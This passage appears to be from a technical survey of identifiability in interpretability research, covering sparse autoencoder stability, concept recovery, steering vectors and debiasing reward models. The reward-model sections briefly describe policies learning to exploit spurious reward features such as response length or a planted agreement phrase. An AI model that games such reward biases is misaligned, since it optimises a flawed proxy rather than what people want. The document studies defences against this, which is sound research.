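We don't know the true features of a language model, if it has any, but we can check whether two sparse autoencoders find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity of the pairs.

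Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which is its direction in the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder vectors and comparing decoder vectors both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. By this definition, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Even when they compared nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

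Features that were easy to interpret did not always reappear. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the second autoencoder had no similar feature. But on average, features that appeared in more runs were easier to describe.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries trained on a language model's activations. The two results are less different than they look, because the average could be 0.80 even if fewer than half of the pairs passed the 0.7 threshold. This would happen if 42% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.67. Song and colleagues also found TopK more consistent than the standard version, but Paulo and Belrose found that it depended more on the starting weights.

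Runs can disagree even if the features are identifiable. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss, so some runs may have stopped at a worse solution. Too little data can also cause disagreement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one design on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million.

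Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an autoencoder trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually agree with one trained on all of it, but only if training approaches the optimum and all optimal solutions have the same features. If either condition fails, more data can't make up for it. They cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues suggesting that the second condition partly fails. Features that change between runs tend to lie in small subspaces that reappear, so the data may determine the subspace but not which directions in it are the features. These unstable features also contributed little to reconstruction.

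### Identifiable autoencoders

Two autoencoders that learn the same dictionary can still use it differently. In the plane example, one encoder could describe (2, 1) with d₁ and d₂, and another with d₁ and d₃. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that uses the same dictionary differently. The paper measures the stability of the codes as well as the dictionary.

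The modified design differs from TopK in three ways. It allows negative weights, so that one direction can represent both a feature and its opposite. It adds a penalty that pushes features likely to be active together towards being perpendicular. It also replaces the simple encoder with one that refines its code in five steps.

They prove that two autoencoders will have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, up to order and sign, if three conditions hold. Both autoencoders must reconstruct the activations well. Features active in any two typical inputs must be close enough to perpendicular. The data must include varied enough combinations of features, so that, for example, no two features always occur together.

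The researchers tested the changes one after another on simulated data and on a layer of Pythia-160M. The table gives the average cosine similarity between matched directions in two runs, and the overlap between the features the two runs used for the same input. An overlap of 1 means the two runs used exactly the same features.

| Design | Simulated: dictionary | Simulated: overlap | Pythia: dictionary | Pythia: overlap |
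|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative weights allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On simulated data, the full design was almost perfectly stable. Part of the improvement came from the simulation itself, where weights could be negative, which the ordinary TopK design doesn't allow. On Pythia, allowing negative weights gave the best stability. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but did slightly worse than TopK on both measures, which Nelson and colleagues blame on the difficulty of training it. On the vision model DINOv2, the gains were also small, and the five-step encoder again reduced stability.

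Wang and colleagues tried to give the features a fixed order. Their design requires the first feature alone to reconstruct the activations as well as possible, then the first two together, and so on. They prove that the best solution has the true features in order of frequency if no weight is negative, some features are more common than others, and the spark condition holds.

In a simulation with 100 features, the average similarity to the true directions was 0.48 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.81 for the ordered design. On Gemma-2-2B, the ordered design's most important features were more stable than those of similar designs without a strict order, but its dictionary as a whole was less stable. Differences in order alone are harmless because researchers can match features afterwards, so the method is useful mainly if it also improves the features themselves.

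### Learning from differences between texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, which is to train on the difference between a model's activations for two texts, without labels for which concepts changed. Suppose one text describes a pretty pink round matte frame and the other an ugly grey round metallic frame. Three concepts differ, and subtracting the activations removes everything the two texts share, such as the shape.

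The method assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts, and that the concepts that vary have linearly independent directions. There therefore can't be more varying concepts than activation dimensions. Concepts that stay fixed don't count towards this limit, because they cancel when one activation is subtracted from another. An autoencoder that reconstructs these differences perfectly recovers the changes in the concepts up to an invertible linear map. To separate individual concepts, it also has to represent the changes with as few non-zero values as possible.

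For example, suppose that a third of the pairs differ only in language, a third only in gender, and a third in both. Separate units for language and gender have an average of (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.33, non-zero values per pair. Units for the sum and difference of the two concepts normally have two non-zero values for every pair, because each concept affects both units. The sparsest solution therefore uses a separate unit for each concept.

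This argument requires pairs varied enough that, for any given concept, every other concept changes in at least one pair where the given one stays the same. If language and gender always changed together, we couldn't use the pairs to tell them apart.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B by matching units to known concepts and measuring the correlations. They compared it with four ordinary sparse autoencoders and with linear probes, which had access to the concept labels.

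| Data | Trained on differences | Best ordinary autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in two languages | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthful answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Flattery of the user | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender in biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The advantage is large when concepts are correlated, as the theory suggests. It is small on the more realistic datasets, and for refusals and biographies it is well within the variation between runs.

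The researchers also learned a direction that changes English words for occupations into French and applied it to words for household objects. It transferred well, while directions from ordinary autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. The theorem assumes that the number of units equals the number of varying concepts. That number is unknown for real text, so the experiments used as many units as the activations have dimensions. In a separate test, adding units beyond the number of varying concepts made steering more accurate but substantially lowered the correlations with the true concepts.

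### Prediction and control without a unique explanation

Many researchers would reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control a network. They point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, without assuming that the model uses those features.

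Ghosh and colleagues' results partly support this view. Autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens had few features in common with the one trained on 500 million, but they preserved the language model's predictions almost as well and were about as good at representing a given concept with a single feature. But how well people could use the features to make a model forget a subject depended heavily on the amount of data and the design.

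Méloux and colleagues trace a dispute about distributed alignment search to this difference in aims. Makelov and colleagues had objected that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation might misrepresent how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied in part that people could still use the explanation to predict and manipulate the network's behaviour. Both can be right, because an intervention through a dormant pathway may reliably change an output even though monitoring that pathway would not show what the network is doing when nobody intervenes.

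Unlike the two formulations of mechanics, which agree about every experiment, rival explanations of a network may agree only about the tests run so far. In the hand-built XOR network, both interpretations predicted every ordinary output, but one failed when someone changed h₁. That difference matters to anyone who plans to edit the network, though not to someone who only wants to predict its outputs.

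### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested so many locations that some gave positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem, since many of them produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

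In the paper's demonstration, researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights. A probe could still use the model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence was positive or negative. A network with random weights passes on some information about the words in its input, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

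The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. They would then report the remaining error and the uncertainty, and compare the result with explicit alternatives. The simplest alternative is the same network with random weights. Other options are to randomise only one block of layers, rotate a representation at random, or use a partly trained copy of the network. If the result is just as strong for the alternative, it is no evidence about what the network has learned.

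This test would reject the flexible alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues, which scored as well on random language models as on trained ones, but not the linear maps, which did well only on trained models. When the paper applied such a test to probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others became much weaker.

Comparing a trained network with a random one doesn't show which of two explanations is correct if both fit the trained network better than the random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards this as the deeper problem and suggests a remedy for each of two cases. If the explanations merely fit the same recorded activations, restricting the form an explanation may take can exclude some of them. If the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, researchers need more targeted interventions. For example, removing one of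 two redundant neurons leaves the output unchanged, but removing both shows that the network relied on them.

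## Which results carry over between areas

A rival circuit, a reasoning shortcut and a shaped reward function can all fit the evidence while differing from the explanation people had in mind, but a result about one doesn't necessarily hold for the others. Some theorems cover several areas. Others carry over only under assumptions that need separate justification in the new area. Some problems are only analogous, so a remedy from one area may be worth trying in another, but nobody has proved that it will work there.

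### Results that hold in every area

Nothing in the general test for identifiability is specific to rewards, concepts or neurons, so it applies to all of them.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) combines the test with Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions by the evidence they need. The lowest rung covers associations, the next covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't settle questions on a higher one. For example, a probe may predict from some activations whether a language model will refuse a request. The activations may cause the refusal, or an earlier concept may affect both. An accurate probe is consistent with either hypothesis, but an experiment that changes the activations can tell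 them apart.

A second shared result is that if two hypotheses produce the same evidence, nothing calculated from that evidence can distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues state this rule for reward functions, but the one-sentence proof doesn't mention rewards. The rule explains why Shapley values can't distinguish the two skull networks, and why the loss can't reveal more about a representation than the predictions do.

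Non-identifiability also limits automated descriptions of features in sparse autoencoders. A language model typically writes a description after seeing texts on which the feature is active, and researchers check whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new texts. If two features are active on exactly the same texts to the same degree, any description will pass this check for both or fail it for both, even though changing one feature might alter the network's output while changing the other has no effect.

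### Spurious features in reward models

Researchers have applied several theorems from causal representation learning in other areas, such as identifiable attribution maps for neural recordings and reward models trained on human choices between responses. If people happened to choose longer responses more often, a reward model may learn to reward length, and a language model trained on its scores will learn to write needlessly long responses.

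*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt and its response as an observation x = g(z), where the latent variables z are properties of the text. The researcher records a surrogate s for the unwanted feature, such as the response's length or the presence of a certain phrase. Latent variables that are statistically dependent on s count as spurious, and the rest as bias-free.

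Their first theorem recovers the bias-free variables as a block, up to an invertible function. It needs at least two values of s, and s must have a rich enough effect on the spurious variables. The argument resembles the one for interventions, with values of s in place of experiments:

1. Training produces a representation whose distribution is the same for every value of s.
2. If the representation depended on a spurious variable, some range of its values would correspond to a set of latent values whose boundary depends on that variable.
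3. By assumption, the probability of any such set differs between at least two values of s. The representation's distribution would then differ too, which contradicts step 1.

An earlier theorem by Kong and colleagues required at least 2k + 1 values of s for k spurious variables, because its proof first recovered each spurious variable separately. The new proof skips that step and allows arbitrary causal links among the latent variables.

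Applying the theorem to reward models requires a new assumption, that people don't care about anything that depends on s. Suppose thorough answers tend to be longer. Thoroughness then depends on length, so it counts as spurious under the theorem, although people may value it for good reasons. The theorem identifies what is independent of the surrogate, which may not be what people want.

In simulations with two values of s, the true and learned bias-free variables explained 83% of each other's variance on average. Ng and colleagues then built a version for text, in which a variational autoencoder learns the two groups of variables and the reward model receives only the bias-free group. They tested it on two datasets with planted biases. In the first, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied correct answers during training. In the second, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and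 negative ones mentioned size. They varied the strength of these links at test time and recorded the lowest accuracy:

| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-free variables only | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Standard with a penalty for depending on s | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The improvement is large, but the theorem doesn't fully explain it. In the first dataset, if both kinds of prompt are equally common, 80% of the responses with the phrase are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness therefore depends on the phrase and formally counts as a spurious variable, so applying the theorem perfectly would discard some of the information the reward model needs.

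In the second dataset, the standard reward model scored 0.31, and a model that received both groups of the autoencoder's variables scored 0.55. Separating the groups added only 0.05, so most of the gain came from using the autoencoder's variables at all. The separation had a clearer effect on a direct measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

### Learning what several labellers share

A second theorem by Ng and colleagues needs no surrogate. It assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of a few latent variables, and that different labellers use different ones. If one labeller uses variables 1 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5, the theorem shows that variables 3 and 4 can be recovered as a block. It also requires that the labellers' weights vary in as many independent directions as there are latent variables, and that the learned model is suitably sparse.

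The proof adapts work by Lachapelle and colleagues on learning many tasks at once, replacing each task with a labeller. The shared variables are the bias-free ones only if every labeller uses all the bias-free variables and no spurious variable influences every labeller. If all the labellers like long answers, length will be among the shared variables, and comparing labellers could not reveal that it is spurious. The theorem also assumes that the researcher observes each person's reward as a noisy number, but most feedback consists of choices. The experiments tested only the method that uses a surrogate.

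### A reward model with two compartments

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted feature. The method splits a language model's representation of a response into a causal part and a non-causal part, and computes the reward from the causal part only. A decoder is trained to rebuild the original representation from the two parts together, and a penalty on each part limits how much information it holds. An adversary is also trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail.

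Their theorem assumes several environments in which only the spurious features change. If the learned representation has the same distribution in all of them, and the environments vary enough, it can't depend on a spurious feature, for the same reason as before, so it must be a function of the true causal factors. The theorem also assumes that those factors are the smallest summary sufficient for predicting the reward, and that the learned representation is sufficient too. The function must therefore be invertible, because merging two values of the factors would produce an even smaller sufficient summary.

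However, the training procedure uses no environment labels, so it doesn't enforce the equal distributions that the theorem requires. The adversary doesn't enforce them either. When a spurious feature predicts people's choices in the training data, the adversary can use it, so the encoder learns to remove it from the non-causal part. The decoder still needs that information, so the encoder may put it in the causal part instead.

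The experiments went better than this argument suggests. In one, Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. Training on these data reduced the standard reward model's average accuracy on the main dialogue tests by 11.4 percentage points, but reduced their model's by 1.7. Without the adversary, their model's accuracy on this test was 3.3 points lower. The method also made the reward for mathematical answers much less sensitive to length.

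A more direct test changed only the final answer in a mathematical solution. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one lowered the new model's reward in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard model. The reverse change raised it in 87% of cases, compared with 64%. This is interventional evidence that the new model's reward responds to whether the answer is correct, but it doesn't show that the causal part contains only things the reward should respond to. On the MATH benchmark, the standard model did better, picking the better solution 60.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the new one.

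### Concepts in language models

Causal representation learning usually tries to recover every latent variable. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) recover only the concepts a researcher cares about. They assume that an observation is x = f(z), where f can be any smooth function that gives a different x for each z. A concept is a direction a in the latent space, and its value is t = a · z. For pictures, t might be how red an object is.

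The evidence is one ordinary dataset and several filtered ones. To make a filtered dataset, someone keeps pictures whose redness appears to be close to a chosen value b, judging it with normally distributed error of variance σ². This multiplies the density of z by a factor proportional to exp(−(t − b)²/2σ²). For two datasets filtered at b₁ and b₂, the original density and the stretching caused by f both cancel, which leaves

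log p₁(x) − log p₂(x) = (b₁ − b₂)t/σ² + constant.

The squares of t cancel as well, so anyone who knows the two densities can calculate the redness of every picture, up to scale and an added constant, without knowing f.

The general theorem covers n concepts with linearly independent directions. Each dataset may be filtered for several concepts at once, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. For any two concepts, some dataset must be filtered for the first but not the second. Typically n + 2 datasets are enough, including the unfiltered one. If there are 1,000 latent variables and a researcher wants to identify five concepts, seven datasets are typically enough, while methods that recover the whole latent space would need about 1,000. Fewer datasets are needed because the rest of the latent space stays unidentified.

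Simulations with two to four concepts agreed with the theorem. A linear map from the learned values explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true ones, and the average correlation between matched concepts was between 0.86 and 0.98.

The language model experiment instead tested a way to steer LLaMA-7B towards truthful answers. Rajendran and colleagues assumed, as earlier work had suggested, that the model already represents truthfulness along a direction. They used pairs of true and false answers to the same question. Subtracting the two representations and averaging over many pairs should cancel everything except truthfulness. Their method gives more weight to questions that resemble the current one. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for a plain average, but the model got worse at predicting ordinary text.

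This experiment assumes that truth is linear, so it can't support the claim that training on varied text identifies such directions. The averaging step also fails if the true answers differ systematically in some other way. For example, if they are usually more cautious, the average will contain caution too. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the common hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions doesn't guarantee identifiability.

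### Adding evidence to a linear problem

Observing a second agent, training on a second task and labelling a few concepts all reduce ambiguity for the same reason. Each source of evidence leaves a set of hypotheses, and using two sources leaves only the hypotheses in both sets. This is true in every area, but how easily someone can work out which hypotheses remain depends on the kind of hypothesis.

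Linear problems are the easiest. When the dynamics and discount factor are known, a softmax agent's policy determines its reward up to the addition of a shaping term from a family that doesn't depend on the true reward. These terms can be added together or rescaled, so they form a subspace. If two agents have the same reward, their policies together determine it up to the terms that belong to both agents' subspaces.

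The agent that chooses between states A and B shows how this works. List its rewards in the order A to A, A to B, B to A, B to B. If the agent cares only about the present, its policy leaves free any change of the form

(p, p, q, q),

because the agent compares only moves from the same state. With a discount factor of 0.5, the free changes have the form

(p/2, p − q/2, q − p/2, q/2).

A change of the second form belongs to the first family only if its first two entries are equal, which requires p = q. All four entries are then equal, so the two agents together determine the reward up to a constant.

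The rank condition of Rolland and colleagues expresses the same fact for any number of states n. The two subspaces have n dimensions each, so if they share only the constant rewards, together they span n + n − 1 = 2n − 1 dimensions, which is the required rank. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) spells out this equivalence.

For three agents, the corresponding matrix must have rank 3n − 1. Three agents can be enough even when no two of them are, just as three planes can meet at a single point even though any two of them share a line.

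Assumptions about the reward can be used in the calculation in the same way as agents. Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of known features restricts the possible changes to the reward to another subspace. If no weighted sum of the features is constant, this also rules out adding a constant to the reward. This is how three accounting quantities could identify a firm's reward exactly.

The argument also explains why some preferences stay hidden no matter how many agents are observed. If no agent can affect the weather, a preference about the weather belongs to every agent's subspace, and so to the intersection of those subspaces.

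Other linear problems work similarly. Recorded activations cannot rule out a linear term that is perpendicular to all the variation in them. New prompts rule out more terms if and only if they make the activations vary in new directions, because the remaining terms must be perpendicular to those directions too.

Some ambiguities about rewards do not have this form. For example, rankings without errors do not determine the reward's scale, and rescaling different rewards produces different sets of rewards. The sets of rewards consistent with the data still intersect, but a single rank calculation no longer describes the intersection.

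### Discrete concepts and circuits

An extractor that reads digits is a map from true digits to concept values. These maps don't form a subspace, so there is no dimension to calculate. Instead, we have to find which maps are consistent with each source of evidence and count those that are consistent with all of them.

Take the digits 0, 1 and 2 again, with known rules and one extractor for both images. The parity task leaves six maps. Now consider two possible second tasks:

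- Is the product of the digits 0? This task alone leaves four maps, and only one of them also fits parity.
- Is at least one of the digits a 1? This task also leaves four maps on its own. The extractor must read 1 as 1, and may read 0 and 2 as either 0 or 2. All four fit parity.

The two options for the second task are equally informative alone, but when combined with the parity task, the first removes every shortcut and the second leaves three. Counting the maps that survive each task separately doesn't reveal this difference. Checking every map is easy with three digits, where there are 27, but with ten digits there are ten billion. Some rules have enough structure for a formula to replace the search. For other rules, there is no general method comparable to calculating a rank.

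The parallel is weaker still for circuits. In experiments, small networks trained on several logic gates tended to have fewer competing explanations than networks trained on one. This resembles the benefit of adding tasks, but the intersection argument doesn't apply. That argument requires each addition to provide more evidence about the same thing, as a second agent does about a reward, and training on another gate produces a network with different weights.

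For a fixed network, each additional intervention adds evidence and can rule out explanations. But nobody has a general description of the explanations that remain, except for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Joshi and colleagues make the related point that when removing a circuit changes the behaviour, the experiment shows the effect of that removal on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour arises only in that circuit.

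### Ambiguity that is harmless in one area only

A theorem that applies in a new area may still be too weak there, because each use tolerates different changes. The table compares three uses. In the last column, the read-out adjusts to keep the network's output the same.

| Change | Recovered hidden cause | Reward function | Contribution of a unit to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | Harmless | Same best policy | Unchanged |
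| Reversing the sign | Harmless | Best policies become the worst | Unchanged |
| Adding a constant | Harmless | Same best policy | Changes |
| Mixing in another variable | Variables no longer separate | Best policy usually changes | Usually changes |

The clearest difference between the areas is whether a reversed sign matters. A unit that represents brightness with its sign reversed is as useful as one that represents brightness, since one labelled picture is enough to identify the sign. Reversing the sign of a reward, however, makes the agent avoid everything it would otherwise seek. In Skalse and colleagues' list of reward ambiguities, every rescaling is by a positive number.

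In causal representation learning, a guarantee of recovery "up to order and scale" usually allows negative scales. That would be inadequate for a reward function, because a negative scale reverses its preferences. The theorem of Rajendran and colleagues has this gap. It could guarantee perfect recovery of truthfulness in this sense without establishing which end of the scale is true. Their steering method gets the sign from labelled pairs of true and false answers.

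The reward models avoid the problem by training a read-out on people's choices, which determine the sign, rather than treating a recovered latent variable as the reward. Even a nonlinear mixture of the bias-free variables is then acceptable, provided the read-out is flexible enough to undo it. Ng and colleagues use a small nonlinear network as the read-out. Yang and colleagues use a linear one, which might not be able to use variables recovered only up to an arbitrary invertible function.

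With contributions, the trouble comes from mixing. Suppose a network's representation of an input is z = (1, 2) and its read-out has weights (3, 1). The output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, so the two units contribute 3 and 2. Now replace the first unit by the sum of both. The representation becomes (3, 2), and weights of (3, −2) give the same output for every input, because

3(z₁ + z₂) − 2z₂ = 3z₁ + z₂.

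For this input, the contributions are now 9 and −4. The second unit represents the same variable and has the same activation in both networks, but it adds 2 to the output in one and subtracts 4 in the other. We therefore can't determine a unit's contribution just from what it represents, because the contribution also depends on what the other units represent.

The theorems about classifiers identify representations up to changes like this one. That is enough to tell whether a linear probe will find brightness in another network with the same predictions, but not enough to credit part of a prediction to a particular unit. If the evidence determines the units' values up to order and scale, it also determines their contributions, because multiplying a unit's value by c divides its weight by c. If a constant may also be added to each value, the evidence determines only differences in contribution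 between two inputs.

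## The assumptions behind the guarantees

A theorem applies in a new area only if its assumptions hold there. The table lists the main results, each with the assumption it depends on most.

| Result | What it recovers | Main assumption | Can anyone test it? | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two networks with equal predictions | One representation from the other, up to a linear map | Linear read-outs and enough varied labels | Yes, by inspecting the networks | Information that the read-outs ignore can differ freely |
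| Latent variables from labels | Variables that affect the labels, up to a linear map | Log-odds are linear in the true variables | In part | The network stores curved versions of the variables |
| Latent variables from several environments | Single variables, often with their causal graph | Each variable changes separately enough from the others | Only with outside knowledge of the changes | Some variables stay mixed |
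| Reward from two agents | The reward, up to a constant | Softmax choices, with known discount factors and dynamics | In part, because the two agents' choices can contradict it | The inferred reward can reverse the true preferences |
| Reward from an agent with an unknown planner | The reward | A judgment about what counts as rational | No | A reward and its negative fit equally well |
| Concepts from task labels | Concepts and rule, up to order and relabelling | The task has no deterministic shortcuts | Only by someone who knows the true concepts and rule | Wrong concepts give the right labels |
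| Concepts from annotations | Activations that depend only on their concepts | Activations contain nothing beyond the concept and noise | Yes, on annotated data | Activations leak other information |
| Attribution axioms | A single scoring method | The axioms suit the user's question | Yes, by querying the model | The score answers a different question |
| Sparse autoencoders | Features and codes, up to order and scale | Activations combine a few features, in varied combinations | In part, through the reconstruction error | Different runs can find different features |
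| Interchange interventions | The place where a network stores a variable | The alignment map is simple, usually linear | Not by interventions that use the map | Almost any algorithm fits any network that solves the task |

People can fully test only assumptions about things they can inspect, such as a network's last layer. Other assumptions concern the latent variables. For example, Nelson and colleagues discuss a theorem about networks that learn by matching altered copies of the same input. The theorem assumes that the alterations change the latent variables equally in all directions, which nobody can check without knowing those variables.

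### Turning probabilities into distances

The results about softmax labels and softmax choices both use an assumed noise curve to convert probabilities into distances. For a classifier, these distances locate an input relative to the classes, while for a person choosing between options they are differences in reward.

Suppose a person prefers Y to X 73.1% of the time, and Z to Y 99.9% of the time. Under the softmax curve, the gaps in reward are 1 and 6.9, so the second is 6.9 times the first. If the person's errors follow a normal distribution instead, the second gap is only 5.0 times the first.

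This can change a decision, such as the choice between Y for certain and a gamble that gives Z with probability 1/7 and X otherwise. The gamble is better if the gap between Y and Z is more than six times the gap between X and Y. The softmax curve therefore favours the gamble, and the normal curve favours Y. A wrong inverse temperature would not change this choice, because it multiplies both gaps by the same number, but a wrong curve changes their ratio.

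We can test the curve by checking whether the gaps add up. If Y beats X and Z beats Y, each 73.1% of the time, the softmax curve predicts that Z beats X 88.1% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 89.1%. Telling these apart takes roughly 4,000 answers to the same question. The curves differ more for large gaps, but people then make so few real errors that occasional careless answers can outnumber them.

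Careless labelling distorts a classifier's representation in the same way. Suppose the log-odds between two classes equal an object's size, but labellers assign random labels to 2% of the pictures. The log-odds in the data are then 1.9 for an object of size 2 and 4.6 for an object of size 10. A network that fits these labels perfectly will represent the second object as about 2.4 times as large as the first, when it is five times as large.

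With many classes, part of the softmax assumption is testable. If n latent variables determine the log-odds linearly, the log-odds can vary in at most n directions, however many classes there are. Passing this test would show that some set of n variables has linear log-odds, but not that size is one of them. (The theorem about concepts learned from task labels needs no noise curve, because it assumes that the concepts determine the label and uses extremality to rule out hedging.)

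### Nearly equal outputs, different representations

Many of the theorems also assume that training reaches an exact optimum, or that two networks give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked what happens when the probabilities are only nearly the same. They proved that the representations can still be completely different. Their main construction has four steps:

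1. Give each label a vector of the same length ρ, pointing in its own direction. Place the representation of each input closest to the direction of its correct label.
2. Build a second model by shuffling the labels among these directions. Move each input along with its label, keeping the angle between them the same.
3. The shuffle changes which labels are neighbours. For some shuffles, no linear map turns one model's representations into the other's.
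4. Increase ρ. Both models become almost certain of the correct label, so their probabilities become nearly equal, but the representations of the inputs don't move.

Nielsen and colleagues measured how much two models' probabilities differed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of one model's probabilities to the other's. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as ρ rose from 3 to 18. But the average canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

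The divergence is small despite the difference because it gives little weight to unlikely labels. Suppose both models give "truck" a probability of 99.99% for some picture. One gives "automobile" 0.0099% and "ship" 0.0001%, and the other swaps these two values. The divergence is only about 0.0005, but the log-odds between "automobile" and "ship" are 4.6 in one model and −4.6 in the other. The proof of the linear result relies on these log-odds.

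Cross-entropy loss has the same weakness. If each input has only one correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss even though no linear map relates their representations.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar shuffle in networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the "truck" pictures lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another they lay between "automobile" and "horse". The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation between the representations was only 0.55, so similar losses don't guarantee similar representations. The result is weaker evidence about networks with nearly equal probabilities, because the divergence between these two was about 1.1. The representations also had only two dimensions, which leaves room for few neighbours around each class.

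To rule out such cases, the paper defines a stricter distance between models. It compares log probabilities after dividing them by how much the log-odds vary, so differences between unlikely labels count too. If this distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, their dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, on a scale from 0 to 1 that allows for linear differences. The theorem also requires:

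- label vectors that are varied enough, even after leaving one label out;
- log-odds that vary between inputs;
- representations whose covariance matrices are invertible.

The guarantee is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of dimensions. This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.00065 for 768. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55, so the guarantee is uninformative for them. In simpler simulations, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations, so ordinary training may do better than the worst case.

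Anyone with two networks can calculate this distance between them. Calculating the distance from a network to the true probabilities is much harder, because a label with a true probability of one in a million hardly ever appears in the data. A low test loss therefore can't show that a classifier has recovered the true latent variables, even if the softmax assumption is correct.

Rare actions cause the same difficulty in reward learning. For a softmax agent with β = 1, taking a bad action once in a billion times instead of once in a million lowers the action's inferred advantage by 6.9. Few datasets could distinguish the two frequencies.

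### Factors that never vary separately

If two factors always change together in the evidence, the evidence can't show which of them matters. Joshi and colleagues, in their paper on causality in interpretability, give the example of texts whose sentiment and topic always change together. For the same reason, we can't assign credit between two identical sensors, separate two features that are always active together, or learn a rule for combinations of digits that never appear in training.

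The theorems usually require only that the factors sometimes vary separately, but with limited data, how often they do so also matters. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.99 between two factors makes the variance of their estimated effects about 50 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

Researchers can check for this problem only in factors they have thought of. If they think of topic, for example, they can look for positive and negative texts on the same topic. Joshi and colleagues also blame this problem when probes built on sparse autoencoders fail on new kinds of text. In their view, the training data did not determine which features should generalise.

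The evidence also has to cover the actions that people will take later. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. Suppose they vary independently and by the same amount. Each unit of LDL raises a heart-disease score by 2, and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. In ordinary data, an extra unit of total cholesterol consists on average of half a unit of each kind, so the score rises by ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½.

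A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease fits these data perfectly and predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise the score by ½. But a treatment that adds one unit of LDL raises the score by 2, and one that adds a unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Both treatments raise total cholesterol by 1, so raising it has no single effect.

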